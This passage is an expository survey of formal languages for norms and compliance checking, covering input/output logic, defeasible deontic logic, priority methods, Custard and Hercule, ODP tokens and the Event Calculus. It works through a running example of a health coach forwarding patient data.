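In the running example, with f for forwarding the data and n for notifying the patient as before, the ban is (⊤, ¬f), which always applies. The duty to notify is (f, n), and the rule against false notices is (¬f, ¬n). Suppose the coach has forwarded the data, so A = {f}. The ban and the duty to notify both apply, and the output is Cn({¬f, n}). The same norms produced Chisholm's contradiction in standard deontic logic, but here the output is consistent because the fact f is part of the input and is not added to the output.

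Of the three further operations, out₂ allows reasoning by cases, out₃ allows outputs to be reused as inputs, and out₄ allows both. In Steen's example, a driver who has parked ought to get a ticket or a fine. If she gets a ticket, she ought to pay it, and if she gets a fine, she ought to pay it. Only out₄ yields the duty to pay, because the derivation has to reuse "ticket or fine" as an input and then consider each case.

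*Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas, 2023) describes the same four systems through rules that derive new pairs from old ones. One rule strengthens the input, so a ban on forwarding data also applies on Tuesdays. Dyadic deontic logic does not allow this inference in general. Another rule weakens the output, which brings back Ross's paradox, because a duty to notify then implies a duty to notify or sell the data. Xavier Parent and van der Torre have developed versions without output weakening, which Steen expects to be able to automate but has not yet implemented.

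Reusing outputs also brings back Chisholm's contradiction. With out₃, the obligation ¬f becomes an input alongside the fact f. Everything follows from that pair, so every norm applies and the output contains both n and ¬n.

Makinson and van der Torre (2001) address this by adding a set of *constraints* C with which the output must be consistent. If the full set of norms fails this test, the logic uses the maximal subsets that pass it, meaning that restoring any omitted norm would cause a failure. Here C = {f}, since the coach can't undo the forwarding. Any subset that includes the ban produces ¬f and fails. The only maximal subset contains the other two norms, and its output is n, so she ought to notify the patient.

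The constraints C should contain whatever the agent can no longer change. If C is empty and the output need only be consistent with itself, there are three maximal subsets, and the strongest conclusion they share is ¬f ∨ n, "don't forward, or notify". That is useless to a coach who has already forwarded the data. When C does contain these facts, the output omits the broken ban, even though the ban is still in force. A compliance checker therefore needs to run the logic twice, once without constraints to find the breach and once with them to find what the coach should do next.

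Constraints also handle plain conflicts. If a court forbids the notice, we add (c, ¬n), where c is "there is a court order". One maximal subset then yields n and another yields ¬n. *Skeptical* output keeps only what every maximal subset yields, so the coach has no instruction about notifying. *Credulous* output keeps whatever any of them yields, so she has instructions both to notify and not to notify.

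The emergency clause is harder to write. Steen's program computes only obligations, so the permission has to become a condition on the ban, written (¬e, ¬f), where e is "there is an emergency". The ban then applies only if ¬e follows from the facts, so a coach could escape it just because nobody recorded whether there was an emergency.

The program, called *rio*, reduces these computations to a series of satisfiability problems, each of which involves checking whether some assignment of true and false makes every formula in a list true. It returns a finite list from which all the obligations follow, whereas most earlier work tested whether one given obligation was in the output. The list suits an agent that doesn't know in advance which duties to ask about. Testing a single obligation without constraints is coNP-complete for all four operations, about as hard as proving a formula of propositional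 logic. Constraints move the problem up a level in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes, and in the worst case *rio* has to examine every subset of the norms, so each additional norm can double the work. *rio* also handles only propositional formulas, while rules about "every third party" need first-order logic. An existing input/output encoding of the EU's data-protection law uses first-order logic, and Steen names it as the next step for *rio*.

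### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic is much faster and treats exceptions as its normal business. Guido Governatori and others have developed it over many years. It has three kinds of rule:

- A *strict rule* (→) has no exceptions. If something is a blood pressure reading, it is health data.
- A *defeasible rule* (⇒) gives its conclusion unless a conflicting rule prevents it. A subscript shows whether the conclusion is an obligation (⇒_O) or a permission (⇒_P).
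- A *defeater* (⇝) can block a conclusion but can't establish one.

A priority relation, >, records which rule prevails over which. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, also use *compensation chains*. In the chain a ⊗ b, a is obligatory, and b becomes obligatory if someone violates a. They illustrate this with Australian credit law, which forbids lending without a licence and sets a penalty of 2,000 units for doing so. The running example has the same shape:

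- r₁: ⇒_O ¬f ⊗ n
- r₂: e ⇒_P f
- r₂ > r₁

Here r₁ combines the ban with the duty to notify, and r₂ is the emergency clause, which prevails over the ban.

*Governing Governance* (2017) describes proofs in defeasible logic as a kind of debate: propose a conclusion, find every counter-argument, and look for an answer to each. In the version of Governatori and colleagues, an obligation to do q is provable if it is already among the facts, or if it passes three tests:

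1. The facts do not directly exclude it, for instance by listing a permission to do the opposite.
2. Some obligation rule for q applies.
3. Every rule for the opposite of q either fails to apply or loses to a stronger, applicable rule for q. If the opposing rule is a permission or a defeater, only an obligation rule can defeat it.

q is permitted only if some permissive rule for q applies and a stronger rule for q defeats every applicable obligation to do the opposite.

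Suppose the vault's log records that the coach forwarded the data during an emergency, so the facts are f and e. The ban, O¬f, cannot be proved. The facts do not exclude it, and r₁ applies, but r₂ supports the opposite and also applies, because e is a fact, and no obligation rule is stronger than r₂. The permission, Pf, can be proved, because r₂ applies and the only opposing rule, r₁, is weaker. The obligation to give notice, On, cannot be proved, because the chain reaches n only if O¬f is provable and violated. The coach therefore owes no notice.

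| Recorded facts | Forwarding | Notifying |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarded, emergency | Permitted | Not required |
| Forwarded | Forbidden | Required |
| Did not forward | Forbidden | Not required |
| None | Forbidden | Required |

When nobody has recorded an emergency, r₂ doesn't apply and the ban stands, so incomplete records no longer exempt the coach. But the last row is clearly wrong. Governatori and colleagues explain in prose that the next duty in a chain arises after a violation, but their definition also counts a duty as violated if the facts don't list its fulfilment. This makes sense for a duty to pay, since an unrecorded payment probably didn't happen. With a ban, however, a coach with an empty log already has to send a notice. A program that uses these definitions has to add "did not forward" to the facts itself.

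The rules above treat the notice as a remedy for a breach. If the patient must be told about any forwarding, even in an emergency, the duty to notify has to be a separate rule outside the chain, f ⇒_O n. The two readings of the original clause therefore have different formalisations.

The chain also affects what counts as compliance. Under a ⊗ b, someone who violates a and then does b has complied, though to a lower degree. Governatori and colleagues motivate this with an invoice that is due in seven days, or later with 5 per cent interest, or later still with 10 per cent. A customer who pays the full 10 per cent has complied with the contract. This is reasonable for late payment, but much less reasonable for an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty, or a coach who leaks a medical file and promptly sends an email about it. Separate rules are safer when the breach is a wrong in itself, because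 the first violation is still recorded.

If the drafter forgets to write r₂ > r₁, the emergency rule still blocks the ban, but it no longer establishes a permission. Forwarding is then only *weakly* permitted, meaning that no prohibition of it is provable. Two unranked obligations block each other in the same way. Governatori and colleagues consider a park with one rule that forbids vehicles to enter and another that requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule has priority, an ambulance driver may enter and may also stay out, which is consistent but gives her little guidance.

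Because of this restraint, the conclusions can be computed in time proportional to the size of the rule set, so a hospital could run thousands of rules on every request for data. The speed comes with a restricted language, in which conditions and conclusions are simple statements or their negations. There is no "or", so the logic can't reason by cases as out₂ does. The 2012 version also doesn't represent time, although later extensions do, so another program has to decide whether the coach notified the patient within a day.

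Recent work puts the logic inside larger systems. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses it to encode laws for robots. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* cites Governatori's 2024 implementation in answer set programming. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee et al., 2026) uses language models to turn institutional policies into machine-readable form and record which rule overrides which, but leaves reasoning about the overrides to a later layer.

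### Where priorities come from

Lawyers resolve conflicts between norms with three old maxims: the higher norm prevails over the lower, the later over the earlier, and the more specific over the more general. A court order therefore outranks the coach's terms of service, this year's consent form replaces last year's, and the emergency clause prevails over the general ban. A program can check specificity directly. One norm is more specific than another if its condition implies the other's condition, but not the reverse.

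The maxims that rank norms by authority, date and specificity leave many conflicts unresolved. Clauses of the same contract have the same rank and usually the same date. Specificity can't rank norms whose conditions merely overlap, such as a permission to forward data in an emergency and an absolute ban on forwarding data about children. The maxims can also conflict with each other. If the vault provider adopts a new general ban on forwarding, the ban is later but the old emergency clause is more specific, so someone has to rank the maxims too.

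Steen tests *rio* on a real dispute of this kind. In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the European Central Bank's bond-buying programme. The German court held that the European court had made a serious methodological error by omitting an assessment of adequacy, but the European court considered its ruling sound without one. Steen encodes the dispute as seven statements of fact and nine norms.

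Without constraints, the norms yield a contradiction. With constraints and no priorities, *rio* derives only that the German court must follow the ruling if the ruling is methodologically sound. Ranking the norms by specificity puts "don't follow a ruling that exceeds the European court's powers" above "follow the European court's rulings", and the German court must then follow the ruling if and only if it is sound. Specificity can't settle whether the court must follow the ruling, because the two norms about soundness have the same condition and opposite conclusions. The German court must not follow the ruling if Steen ranks its norms first, and must follow it if he ranks the European court's norms first.

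Even a complete ranking may not be enough. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, use a puzzle about Corporal O'Reilly, who has orders from three officers. The Captain wants the heating on in winter. The Major, who outranks the Captain, wants the window shut in winter. The Colonel, who outranks both, wants the window open whenever the heating is on. It is winter, and the ranking is clear, but three published methods give three answers:

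| Method | O'Reilly's duties | Whose order gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Heating on, window shut | The Colonel's |
| Reduction | Heating on, window open | The Major's |
| Optimization | Window shut | The Captain's |

Greedy repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order whose condition already holds. The heating is off at the start, so Greedy applies the Major's order before the Colonel's condition is met. Once the heating is on, the Colonel's order would cause a contradiction. Reduction starts with a candidate for the final set of duties, treats every order that would apply under that set as unconditional, and accepts the set if Greedy then reproduces it. Optimization first selects the highest-ranking orders that O'Reilly can obey together, and drops the Captain's.

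Liao and colleagues show that the strength of a chain of reasoning depends on its weakest norm under Greedy and on its last norm under Reduction. The argument for opening the window uses the Captain's order and ends with the Colonel's, so it is the weakest argument in the puzzle under Greedy and the strongest under Reduction. A specification that lists priorities is therefore incomplete unless it also names a method for applying them.

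Another limitation of priorities is that many small duties can never add up to a large one. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) addresses this by giving each duty a level and a weight. A solver first minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties. Levels suit the paper's example of a parent who has promised to meet a friend for dinner when her child needs to go to hospital, since no number of dinner promises should outweigh taking the child to hospital. Weights are for duties that can accumulate, so if three lesser duties together matter as much as a fourth, each of the three gets weight k and the fourth gets 3k.

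With those weights, fulfilling the three duties is as good as fulfilling the fourth, so the weights alone don't determine which to choose. The totals also depend on how the drafter divides the text. If she splits a duty to notify into separate duties to report the date, the recipient and the contents, and gives each the original weight, she triples its importance without deciding to. Using weights also requires everyone to accept that the duties are comparable on one scale, a stronger assumption than a ranking needs.

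### Does a ranking only move the judgement?

An obvious objection is that the drafter had already made the moral decision in the running example. She decided that an emergency matters more than confidentiality when she wrote r₂ > r₁, and the proof procedure only reproduced that decision. Steen accepts that the ranking comes from outside the logic, and that *rio* therefore does not settle whether the German court was right.

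Moral particularists, following the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, go further and hold that a consideration which favours an act in one case may count against it in another, so no ranking fixed in advance can be right for every case. John Horty responds by deriving the priorities themselves from rules. For example, one rule could put the emergency clause above the ban, and another could reverse this if the patient has refused in writing to let anyone share her data. But rules about priorities can conflict too, and at some point a person has to choose between them.

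I'd put the reply on more modest ground.

Moving the judgement is useful if people can then inspect it. In Steen's case, the two courts agree on most of the norms, and the encoding traces their dispute to one pair of norms about soundness. In the running example, a patient who objects to the emergency exception can point to r₂ > r₁ and ask for a different ranking, and the provider's decision will apply to every other patient too. Explicit priorities help with conflicts that somebody foresaw, but they do little for a coach who faces a new one.

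Rankings also tend to leave no record of the overridden norm. In a 2011 paper on particularism, Parent points out that neither Dancy nor Horty connects the debate with violations and the duties that follow from them. Suppose the court order outranks the duty to notify, and the coach stays silent as the court requires. In defeasible deontic logic, the duty to notify is then unprovable, just as if she had never forwarded anything. If the patient should be told once the order expires, the drafter has to write that duty as a separate rule.

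## Norms as expectations between named parties

In the logics described so far, the formula On means that the coach ought to notify the patient, but it does not specify who may demand an explanation if the coach doesn't. Munindar Singh, Amit Chopra and their colleagues include that person by treating a norm as an expectation that one named party has of another. With their languages, one can compute from ordinary records, such as a hospital's database, which expectations people have met or broken.

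### Who answers to whom

The lecture slides *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (Singh, 2025) sort obligations by how many parties they name. "It is obligatory that the patient learns of the transfer" makes nobody responsible, while "The coach must send a notice" makes one party responsible. A directed norm names both an *expectee*, who has to account for what happens, and an *expecter*, who has standing to ask for that account. Singh's earlier work on scientific networks also names the organisation in which the norm holds, because the expecter can complain to it.

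A norm's direction determines who may change it. The expecter can release the other party or assign her standing to someone else. The expectee can delegate the task, or cancel the norm and risk a sanction. The patient can waive the notice that the coach owes her, but the vault provider can't. Nobody can acquire a claim by announcing it. If the patient writes that the coach is now committed to ringing her every morning, the coach isn't committed, and Singh's slides label such a message "delusional".

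The idea comes from law. Hohfeld arranged legal relations in pairs, so that whatever one party has, another party has the counterpart. In Singh's wording, the pairs are:

| One party has | The other has | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | The patient can insist on a notice, and the coach must send it. |
| Privilege | Exposure | The coach may forward data in an emergency, and the patient has no claim that she refrain. |
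| Power | Liability | The patient can consent, which puts the vault provider under a duty. |
| Immunity | Disability | The vault provider cannot consent on the patient's behalf. |

*DPCL* (2022), a later norm language that also draws on Hohfeld, rests on the hypothesis that rewriting rules can turn specifications of duties into ones of powers. For example, a duty to notify a patient might become the patient's power to trigger a penalty if no notice arrives. The paper leaves testing this hypothesis to future work.

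### Custard and its four types of norm

Custard, the language that Chopra and Singh published in 2016, starts from database tables. Each kind of event has its own table, and each row has a key and a time. A norm consists of a type, two parties and up to three clauses:

- **create:** the event that brings an instance of the norm into existence.
- **detach:** the antecedent, which puts the instance into force. An unconditional norm has no such clause.
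- **discharge:** the consequent, which the expecter is waiting for. In a prohibition this clause is called **violate**, because it describes the forbidden event.

The grammar for these clauses is small. An event may have a time interval, which includes its start but not its end. The operators `and`, `or` and `except` combine events, and `where` filters them. An event can be a row in a table, a total over many rows, or a stage in the lifecycle of another norm, so a drafter can write norms about norms.

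The four types differ in who is accountable and in how an instance can end:

| Type | Accountable party | Discharged if | Violated if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The party that commits | The consequent occurs in time | The antecedent occurs but the consequent does not occur in time |
| Prohibition | The party under the ban | The antecedent occurs but the forbidden event does not occur in its period | Both occur |
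| Authorisation | The party that authorises | Both occur | Never |
| Power | The party that confers the power | Both occur | Never |

An instance of any type expires if its antecedent does not occur within its interval. A commitment can be both expired and discharged. For example, a vault provider may promise to act if a condition occurs, then act early, and the condition never occurs.

In Custard, a coach with an authorisation expects the vault provider to let her in, so she has a claim as well as a privilege. This may make the entries for authorisation look odd, since people usually think of the authorised party as the one under scrutiny. The provider would violate the authorisation by locking her out, but Chopra and Singh assume that access-control software prevents this. In 2013, Singh had used the opposite convention, under which the coach violates the authorisation if she reads the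 data when the condition for access doesn't hold. In Hercule, a later language in the same line, wrong access settings are a violation. A "violated authorisation" in an audit report would therefore be the coach's fault under the 2013 convention and the vault provider's under Hercule's.

### The running example in Custard

The example needs five tables, here with readable column names:

```
Allowed(patient, vault, coach, consentNo)        key consentNo
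Accessed(coach, vault, consentNo, accessNo)      key accessNo
Forwarded(coach, outsider, accessNo, forwardNo)  key forwardNo
Notified(coach, patient, forwardNo)              key forwardNo
Emergency(patient, accessNo)                     key accessNo
```

The shared numbers connect the rows. From a row in Forwarded, a program can find the access that supplied the data, then the consent behind that access, and so the patient. The first and third clauses become one prohibition:

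```
prohibition NoForward coach by patient
  create   Allowed and Accessed
  violate  Forwarded except Emergency[0, Forwarded]
```

Each access creates an instance of the norm, and forwarding the data violates that instance unless someone recorded an emergency for that access beforehand. The emergency clause gives the coach a bare privilege, meaning that she may forward the data but nobody has to help her. Custard has no norm type for a bare privilege, so the clause can't be a separate norm.

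The word `patient` in the first line names the prohibiting party, to whom the coach is accountable. A drafter who works in deontic logic never has to choose this party. In Chopra and Singh's own version of this ban, the prohibiting party is the vault provider, so the coach is accountable to the provider and the patient has no standing to demand an explanation from the coach.

The second clause refers to the violation of the first:

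```
commitment TellPatient coach to patient
  create     Allowed and Accessed
  detach     violated NoForward
  discharge  Notified[violated NoForward, violated NoForward + 1]
```

The interval begins at the breach and ends a day later, so a line in the sign-up terms doesn't count as a notice. `Notified` is keyed by the forwarding number, so a coach who forwards the data three times owes three notices. If the patient should hear about every transfer, including those in emergencies, the drafter replaces `violated NoForward` with `Forwarded` throughout.

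Suppose the coach reads the data on Monday, forwards them at ten on Tuesday and writes to the patient on Thursday:

| Time | NoForward | TellPatient |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Created | Created |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Violated | Detached |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | Violated | Violated |
| Thursday | Violated | Violated |

Both breaches stay on the record even after a late notice. Chisholm's contradiction can't arise, because Custard has no rule for deriving one obligation from another. For the same reason, Custard doesn't detect conflicts. If a court forbids the notice and the drafter adds that ban as a prohibition, the coach violates one norm or the other, and Custard has no priorities for deciding which she should obey. Singh advises designers to check that no norm prohibits a party from keeping a commitment, but in 2013 he still listed support for finding inconsistencies as future work.

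The choice of columns in a table can also change what a norm means. Custard matches events on the columns they share. If the Emergency table had no column for the access number, it would have no column in common with Forwarded, and one patient's emergency would excuse every coach in the system.

### From norms to database queries

Custard's compiler takes the tables and norms and generates a query in SQL, the standard database language, for each stage of each norm's life cycle. A hospital can then retrieve all violated instances of TellPatient as if they were rows in a table. Chopra and Singh prove two properties of these queries.

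*Stability* means that once an event has occurred, it can't later turn out not to have occurred. This is harder to guarantee for missing events than for recorded ones. Five hours after the coach forwards the data, the database contains no notice, but she still has nineteen hours to give it, so reporting a violation would be premature. Custard therefore dates the absence of an event to the end of the interval in which it could have happened, and the queries return only events dated before the present. If the coach gives no notice, the violation appears after a full day and remains.

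Custard treats totals in the same way, because a later negative entry could push a sum back below its threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a vault provider promises to declare a third party out of compliance after more than two breaches in a year. A coach who leaks three files in January therefore triggers that promise only when the year ends, even though a count of breaches can never go down.

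The dating rule also undermines another of the paper's examples, in which a vault provider commits to authorising a third party within a day of the patient allowing it, `except` if she has revoked her permission. Because the exception has no time limit, the patient could always revoke later, so the definitions date the condition to the infinitely distant future. No query ever reports a violation, even if the provider throws the consent form away. This mistake is easy to make because the clause reads well in English. Giving the patient one day in which to revoke would fix it.

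The proof of stability assumes that the records are complete up to each deadline. If the coach sends her notice on time but it reaches the database two days late, a query run before it arrives can report a violation that no longer appears in later queries. A provider who intends to impose sanctions should therefore wait for late records or give the coach a way to contest the result.

*Safety* means that a query on a finite database returns a finite answer. Without restrictions on negation, a drafter could write a commitment to everyone who has *not* signed up, and the query would have to list every possible non-member. Custard avoids this by allowing `except` only after an event that limits the results. Neither theorem shows that a specification matches what its drafter meant.

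Chopra and Singh's practical argument for Custard is that its short specifications replace long SQL queries. A four-line authorisation compiles to a 65-line query for its discharged instances. Singh's slides show a larger difference in an online shopping example, in which a seller commits to shipping goods to a buyer who accepts a quote and pays at least 90 per cent of the price within four days. The commitment takes five lines to specify, while the query for violations has 413 lines and all five queries together have 1,060.

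These figures measure the compiler's output, which is longer than what a programmer would need to write. The 65-line query joins three tables and compares some dates. A competent programmer could do that in about ten lines, although Chopra and Singh call the query practically impossible to write by hand. The compiler probably saves more work on queries about missing events, which are harder to write, but the paper doesn't compare the generated queries with handwritten ones.

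The printed query supports their case in another way. The specification requires that the third party get access between one and ten days after its request. The paper's SQL sets the lower limit at zero days, so it also accepts access within the first day. A reader could easily spot that discrepancy in a four-line specification, but not in 65 lines of SQL.

### Consent as a decision and as an act

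In Custard, a patient consents by filling in a form, which adds a row to the table Allowed. This assumes that consent is a communicative act that exercises a power. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, finds that neither this account nor the rival view that consent is an inner choice is adequate alone. An inner choice can't explain how someone else's duties change, since nobody else can observe it. But if consent is only the communicative act, it is hard to explain why it matters that a patient ticked the wrong box.

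Singh uses the philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability. Someone does *wrong* by acting without another person's actual consent, and is *culpable* for acting without believing that person has consented. If a patient ticks the consent box by mistake and the vault provider releases her data, the provider has wronged her but isn't culpable. If she has decided to consent but hasn't told anyone, and the provider releases the data anyway, the provider is culpable but hasn't wronged her. A database of forms can therefore help to establish culpability but not wrongdoing.

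Singh proposes to judge one act of consent by three standards, which he takes from Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication:

- **Objective:** others can observe the consent, and nobody coerced it.
- **Subjective:** the person is mentally fit, pays attention, intends to consent, and has true and complete beliefs about what she is agreeing to.
- **Practical:** the law allows her to consent, for instance at her age, and the recipient neither dominates nor misleads her.

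A Custard specification can include a few of these conditions, such as a minimum age, but most of the others aren't recorded in a table. A form shows that a patient clicked "accept", but people also click it because the terms are long and non-negotiable. Renzo (2022) objects that philosophers have concentrated too much on the person who consents. On his view, full consent also requires the recipient to be sensitive to what that person has in mind. A vault provider that would have released the data whatever the patient wanted doesn't meet that condition, even with a signed form.

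Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, still treats consent as an act but defines it in more detail. An instance of consent has five parts: a giver, a receiver, an action, a stated goal and a set of norms. The norms must include at least one authorisation and one commitment. For example, the patient might authorise the coach to read her blood pressure, and the coach might commit to drawing up an exercise plan. Consent ends when the authorisation expires, the parties withdraw their agreement, the coach achieves the goal, or someone violates one of the norms. Once the coach has finished the plan, the earlier consent no longer permits reading the data.

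The norms inside the consent become active when the consent does. Suppose they also lapse with it. A coach who forwards the data then violates the consent and ends it, along with any duty to notify it contained, just when the patient needs that duty. The drafter should put the duty to notify outside the consent.

### Power without authorisation

Custard distinguishes a power from an authorisation, which gives access to a resource. The patient exercises a power by consenting, and the coach uses an authorisation by downloading the readings. Software can block the download, but whether a form counts as consent depends on rules that people recognise.

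In Singh's model of scientific networks, someone can have a power without authorisation to use it. For example, an administrator may be able to create accounts but need approval first. Before a participant's agent acts, a filter identifies the new norms the act would create, including any that follow from them, and checks that the participant has authorisation for them all. For instance, a laboratory's agent shouldn't commit a researcher to rebooting a colleague's instrument without that colleague's permission.

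A power can also be a burden to the person who has it. Singh imagines that Yong can publish a report just by emailing a website, while Zhang can't. If a rule forbids publication, Yong may break it by accident with an email, but Zhang can't. Similarly, a patient who can consent with one tap is easier to exploit than one who has to sign in person.

Custard's treatment of power is less developed. In Chopra and Singh's example, a public authority empowers registered patients to consent, but the vault provider's commitment depends directly on the table Allowed and doesn't refer to that power. The provider is therefore bound even if an unregistered person fills in the form, and deleting the power from the specification would change nobody's duties. The power has an effect only if the drafter makes the commitment depend on its valid exercise.

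### Hercule and norms over documents

Custard needs tables with columns fixed in advance, but many systems store their records in looser forms. In 2019, Christie and colleagues published the first version of Hercule, which works on a *document store*, a database of separate documents that can each have different fields. Hercule lets drafters define their own types of norm and stages. Its clause for access to patient data avoids the problem in the Custard commitment to authorise third parties, because revocation counts only if it comes between the patient's grant and the recipient's request.

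In that version, each agent runs its own copy of Hercule on the events it knows about, so two parties can disagree about which norms are in force. Singh's slides show how this happens when messages cross. Suppose the coach promises to send the patient monthly reports, and the patient replies that the coach needn't. Before the reply arrives, the coach repeats her promise. The waiver is the last event in the coach's records, so she thinks she owes nothing. The patient still expects a report because her records end with the second promise. Singh calls the parties *aligned* if, whenever the expecter infers a commitment, the expectee infers it too. The reverse isn't necessary, because a coach who sends an unexpected report does no harm.

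The 2021 version of Hercule reduces this problem by storing events on a blockchain, a shared ledger that gives all parties the same history. It stores only the events and lets interested parties compute the state of each norm. People therefore remain free to break a norm and answer for it later, whereas most blockchain contracts are programs that enforce themselves. On a laptop, Christie and colleagues tested four norms about patient records with 200,000 randomly generated histories. The system processed 3,000 to 6,000 changes a second, while the ledger, Hyperledger Fabric, manages around 400 transactions a second. Computing norms is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck, at least for rules as simple as these.

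This speed depends on examining each document in isolation, so everything relevant to a norm has to be in one document. If each patient has a separate history, Hercule can find a coach who broke her promise to one patient, but it can't count her breaches across fifty patients, and an auditor would probably want that count first.

Hercule also lacks some of Custard's stability. It counts a commitment as violated if the condition has occurred and the promised event has not. In one of the test norms, a hospital commits to storing a patient's data after a visit, with no deadline. The generated query lists the hospital as a violator as soon as the doctor writes up the visit, then drops it from the list once the data are stored. To get Custard's behaviour, a drafter has to add a deadline and make sure the query applies it.

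### Obligations as tokens

Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, apply the enterprise language of Open Distributed Processing (ODP) to systems where people work alongside agents based on language models. ODP is an international standard for describing large distributed systems. Its enterprise language represents norms as tokens that participants hold. A *burden* is an obligation, a *permit* is a permission and an *embargo* is a prohibition.

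Participants create, pass on and discharge tokens through *speech acts*, which are messages that change who must or may do what. In the running example, the coach could pass the burden of notifying the patient to a software assistant, and the record of transfers would show that the burden came from the coach. Milosevic and Rabhi stress that intentions can't be transferred. The assistant may form its own plan to send the notice, but it doesn't inherit the coach's concern for the patient. Legal responsibility stays with a person or organisation, however many agents handle the token.

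Their main example is a system that matches patients with clinical trials. Software agents have a permit to assess patients' eligibility and a burden to explain their assessments. They are under an embargo against making the final decision, and a physician holds the burden of making it. When shifts change, that burden passes to another physician. This is simple to build, because checking who must decide only requires finding the token for that burden.

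The tokens handle consent less well because none of the three represents a power. Milosevic and Rabhi express the rule that nobody may access data without consent by requiring a discharged burden of consent for every permit. Read literally, this obliges the patient to consent, although she should be free to refuse. Speech acts could represent the power properly, with the patient's consent as the message that creates the permit. Milosevic and Rabhi also describe their safety properties as provable from the specification, but they give formulas for them without proofs.

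### Duties owed to nobody in particular

Directed norms fit promises and contracts best, because these always have a second party. The second party is less clear when a rule forbids researchers to fabricate results, or forbids a health coach to publish statistics that would stigmatise a whole neighbourhood. Custard's grammar requires two parties for every norm, but the token language doesn't. For example, one of Milosevic and Rabhi's embargoes forbids `ALL` participants to access data without consent, but doesn't name anyone to whom they owe this.

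Singh's model allows a reply, because it treats an organisation as a principal with a role called *self*, through which it can enter into norms with its members. In a network for sharing instruments, members owe it to the network not to share resources with outsiders, and the network can expel those who do. A duty to the public could likewise become a duty to a data-protection authority, which would then be entitled to demand an account from the coach.

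This solves the practical problem, since a duty that nobody can enforce is of little use to a compliance system. But it changes the duty in at least one respect, because the expecter can release the expectee. The authority could therefore excuse the coach from a rule that exists to protect the neighbourhood. To prevent this, the drafter has to limit the authority's power to waive the rule, and that limit is another norm that the authority must owe to somebody. Singh lets organisations be members of larger ones, to which people can take complaints, but some organisation has to be at the top. It can owe duties to its members, but there is no higher body to act as the expecter for its duties to everyone else.

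## Norms as executable rules that track events over time

Custard and Hercule compute the state of a norm when somebody queries the records. A related group of languages treats the specification as a program that runs alongside the system. Each event updates a list of who is obliged, permitted or empowered to do what, so a coach's agent can check the list before it acts, and an auditor can ask about any past moment. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, by Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, describes how to calculate everyone's powers, permissions, obligations and sanctions at a chosen time from the parties' initial powers and duties, the rules, and a time-stamped list of events. Outsiders must be able to observe these events, because the parties may be competitors who keep the workings of their software private.

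### The Event Calculus

One language for such rules is the Event Calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot published in 1986. A *fluent* is a fact that can change over time, such as "the coach owes the patient a notice". The drafter lists which events *initiate* each fluent and which events *terminate* it. A general rule, the same in every specification, then makes fluents persist:

> A fluent holds at time T if an event at some earlier time T′ initiated it, and no event from T′ up to (but not including) T terminated it.

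A fluent can also hold from the start. The persistence rule is another solution to the frame problem. Unlike the situation calculus, the Event Calculus puts events on a numbered timeline, so a drafter can set a deadline by adding 24 hours to the time of an event. The program treats any event missing from the records as not having happened.

### One day to notify the patient

Artikis and colleagues test their approach on a protocol in which a cartographer buys survey data from explorers. An explorer who wins a contract must report the result by a deadline or face a sanction. The same pattern fits the health coach. Here are rules for one coach and one patient, with time in whole hours and a number N for each transfer of data:

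```
emergencyStarts  initiates   mayForward
emergencyEnds    terminates  mayForward
forward(N)       initiates   owesNotice(N)   if mayForward does not hold
notify(N)        terminates  owesNotice(N)
deadline(N)      happens     24 hours after forward(N)
deadline(N)      initiates   sanctioned(N)   if owesNotice(N) holds
```

Suppose the coach forwards data twice, once during an emergency and once after it:

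| Hour | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The emergency starts | She may forward data from hour 3 |
| 5 | She makes transfer 1 | No duty, because `mayForward` holds |
| 8 | The emergency ends | She may not forward data from hour 9 |
| 10 | She makes transfer 2 | She owes a notice from hour 11 |
| 29 | Deadline for transfer 1 | No change, because she owes no notice for it |
| 34 | Deadline for transfer 2 | She still owes the notice, so she is under sanction from hour 35 |
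| 50 | She sends the notice for transfer 2 | She owes nothing from hour 51, but the sanction remains |

A notice at hour 20 would have ended the duty before the deadline and prevented the sanction. If the patient should be told about every transfer, the drafter deletes the condition on the third rule. The coach is then also under sanction for transfer 1 from hour 30.

In the explorers' protocol, the deadline both ends the obligation and triggers the sanction. This is reasonable if a late report is useless to the cartographer. It would be a bad rule for the patient, because a coach who missed the deadline would face a penalty but no longer owe her the information. The rules above therefore keep the obligation in force until the coach sends the notice.

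Small differences between versions of the calculus can also change who faces a sanction. Suppose the coach forwards data and notifies the patient within the same hour, so both events are recorded with the same time. In the version above, the notice cancels the duty at once. *Knowledge Authoring for Rules and Actions* (2023) uses a simplified version in which only a later event can stop a fluent, so the duty would continue despite the notice and end in a sanction. Recording times in smaller units makes such ties less common.

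Some versions include deadlines. *Efficient Temporal Datalog Materialisation for Composite Event Recognition* (2026) studies one in which a rule can schedule a future change, and a repeat of the event that triggered it can optionally postpone that change. Postponement suits a session timeout, which should restart whenever the user does something. It would be a serious mistake in a duty to notify that had no transfer numbers, because a coach could avoid the sanction forever by forwarding more data every day.

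### Large streams and late events

A simple implementation searches the history again for every query, which becomes slow when a vault provider has millions of events. *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus* (Artikis, Sergot and Paliouras, 2015) presents the Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC), which computes and stores the longest unbroken intervals during which each fluent holds, so that later queries need only a lookup.

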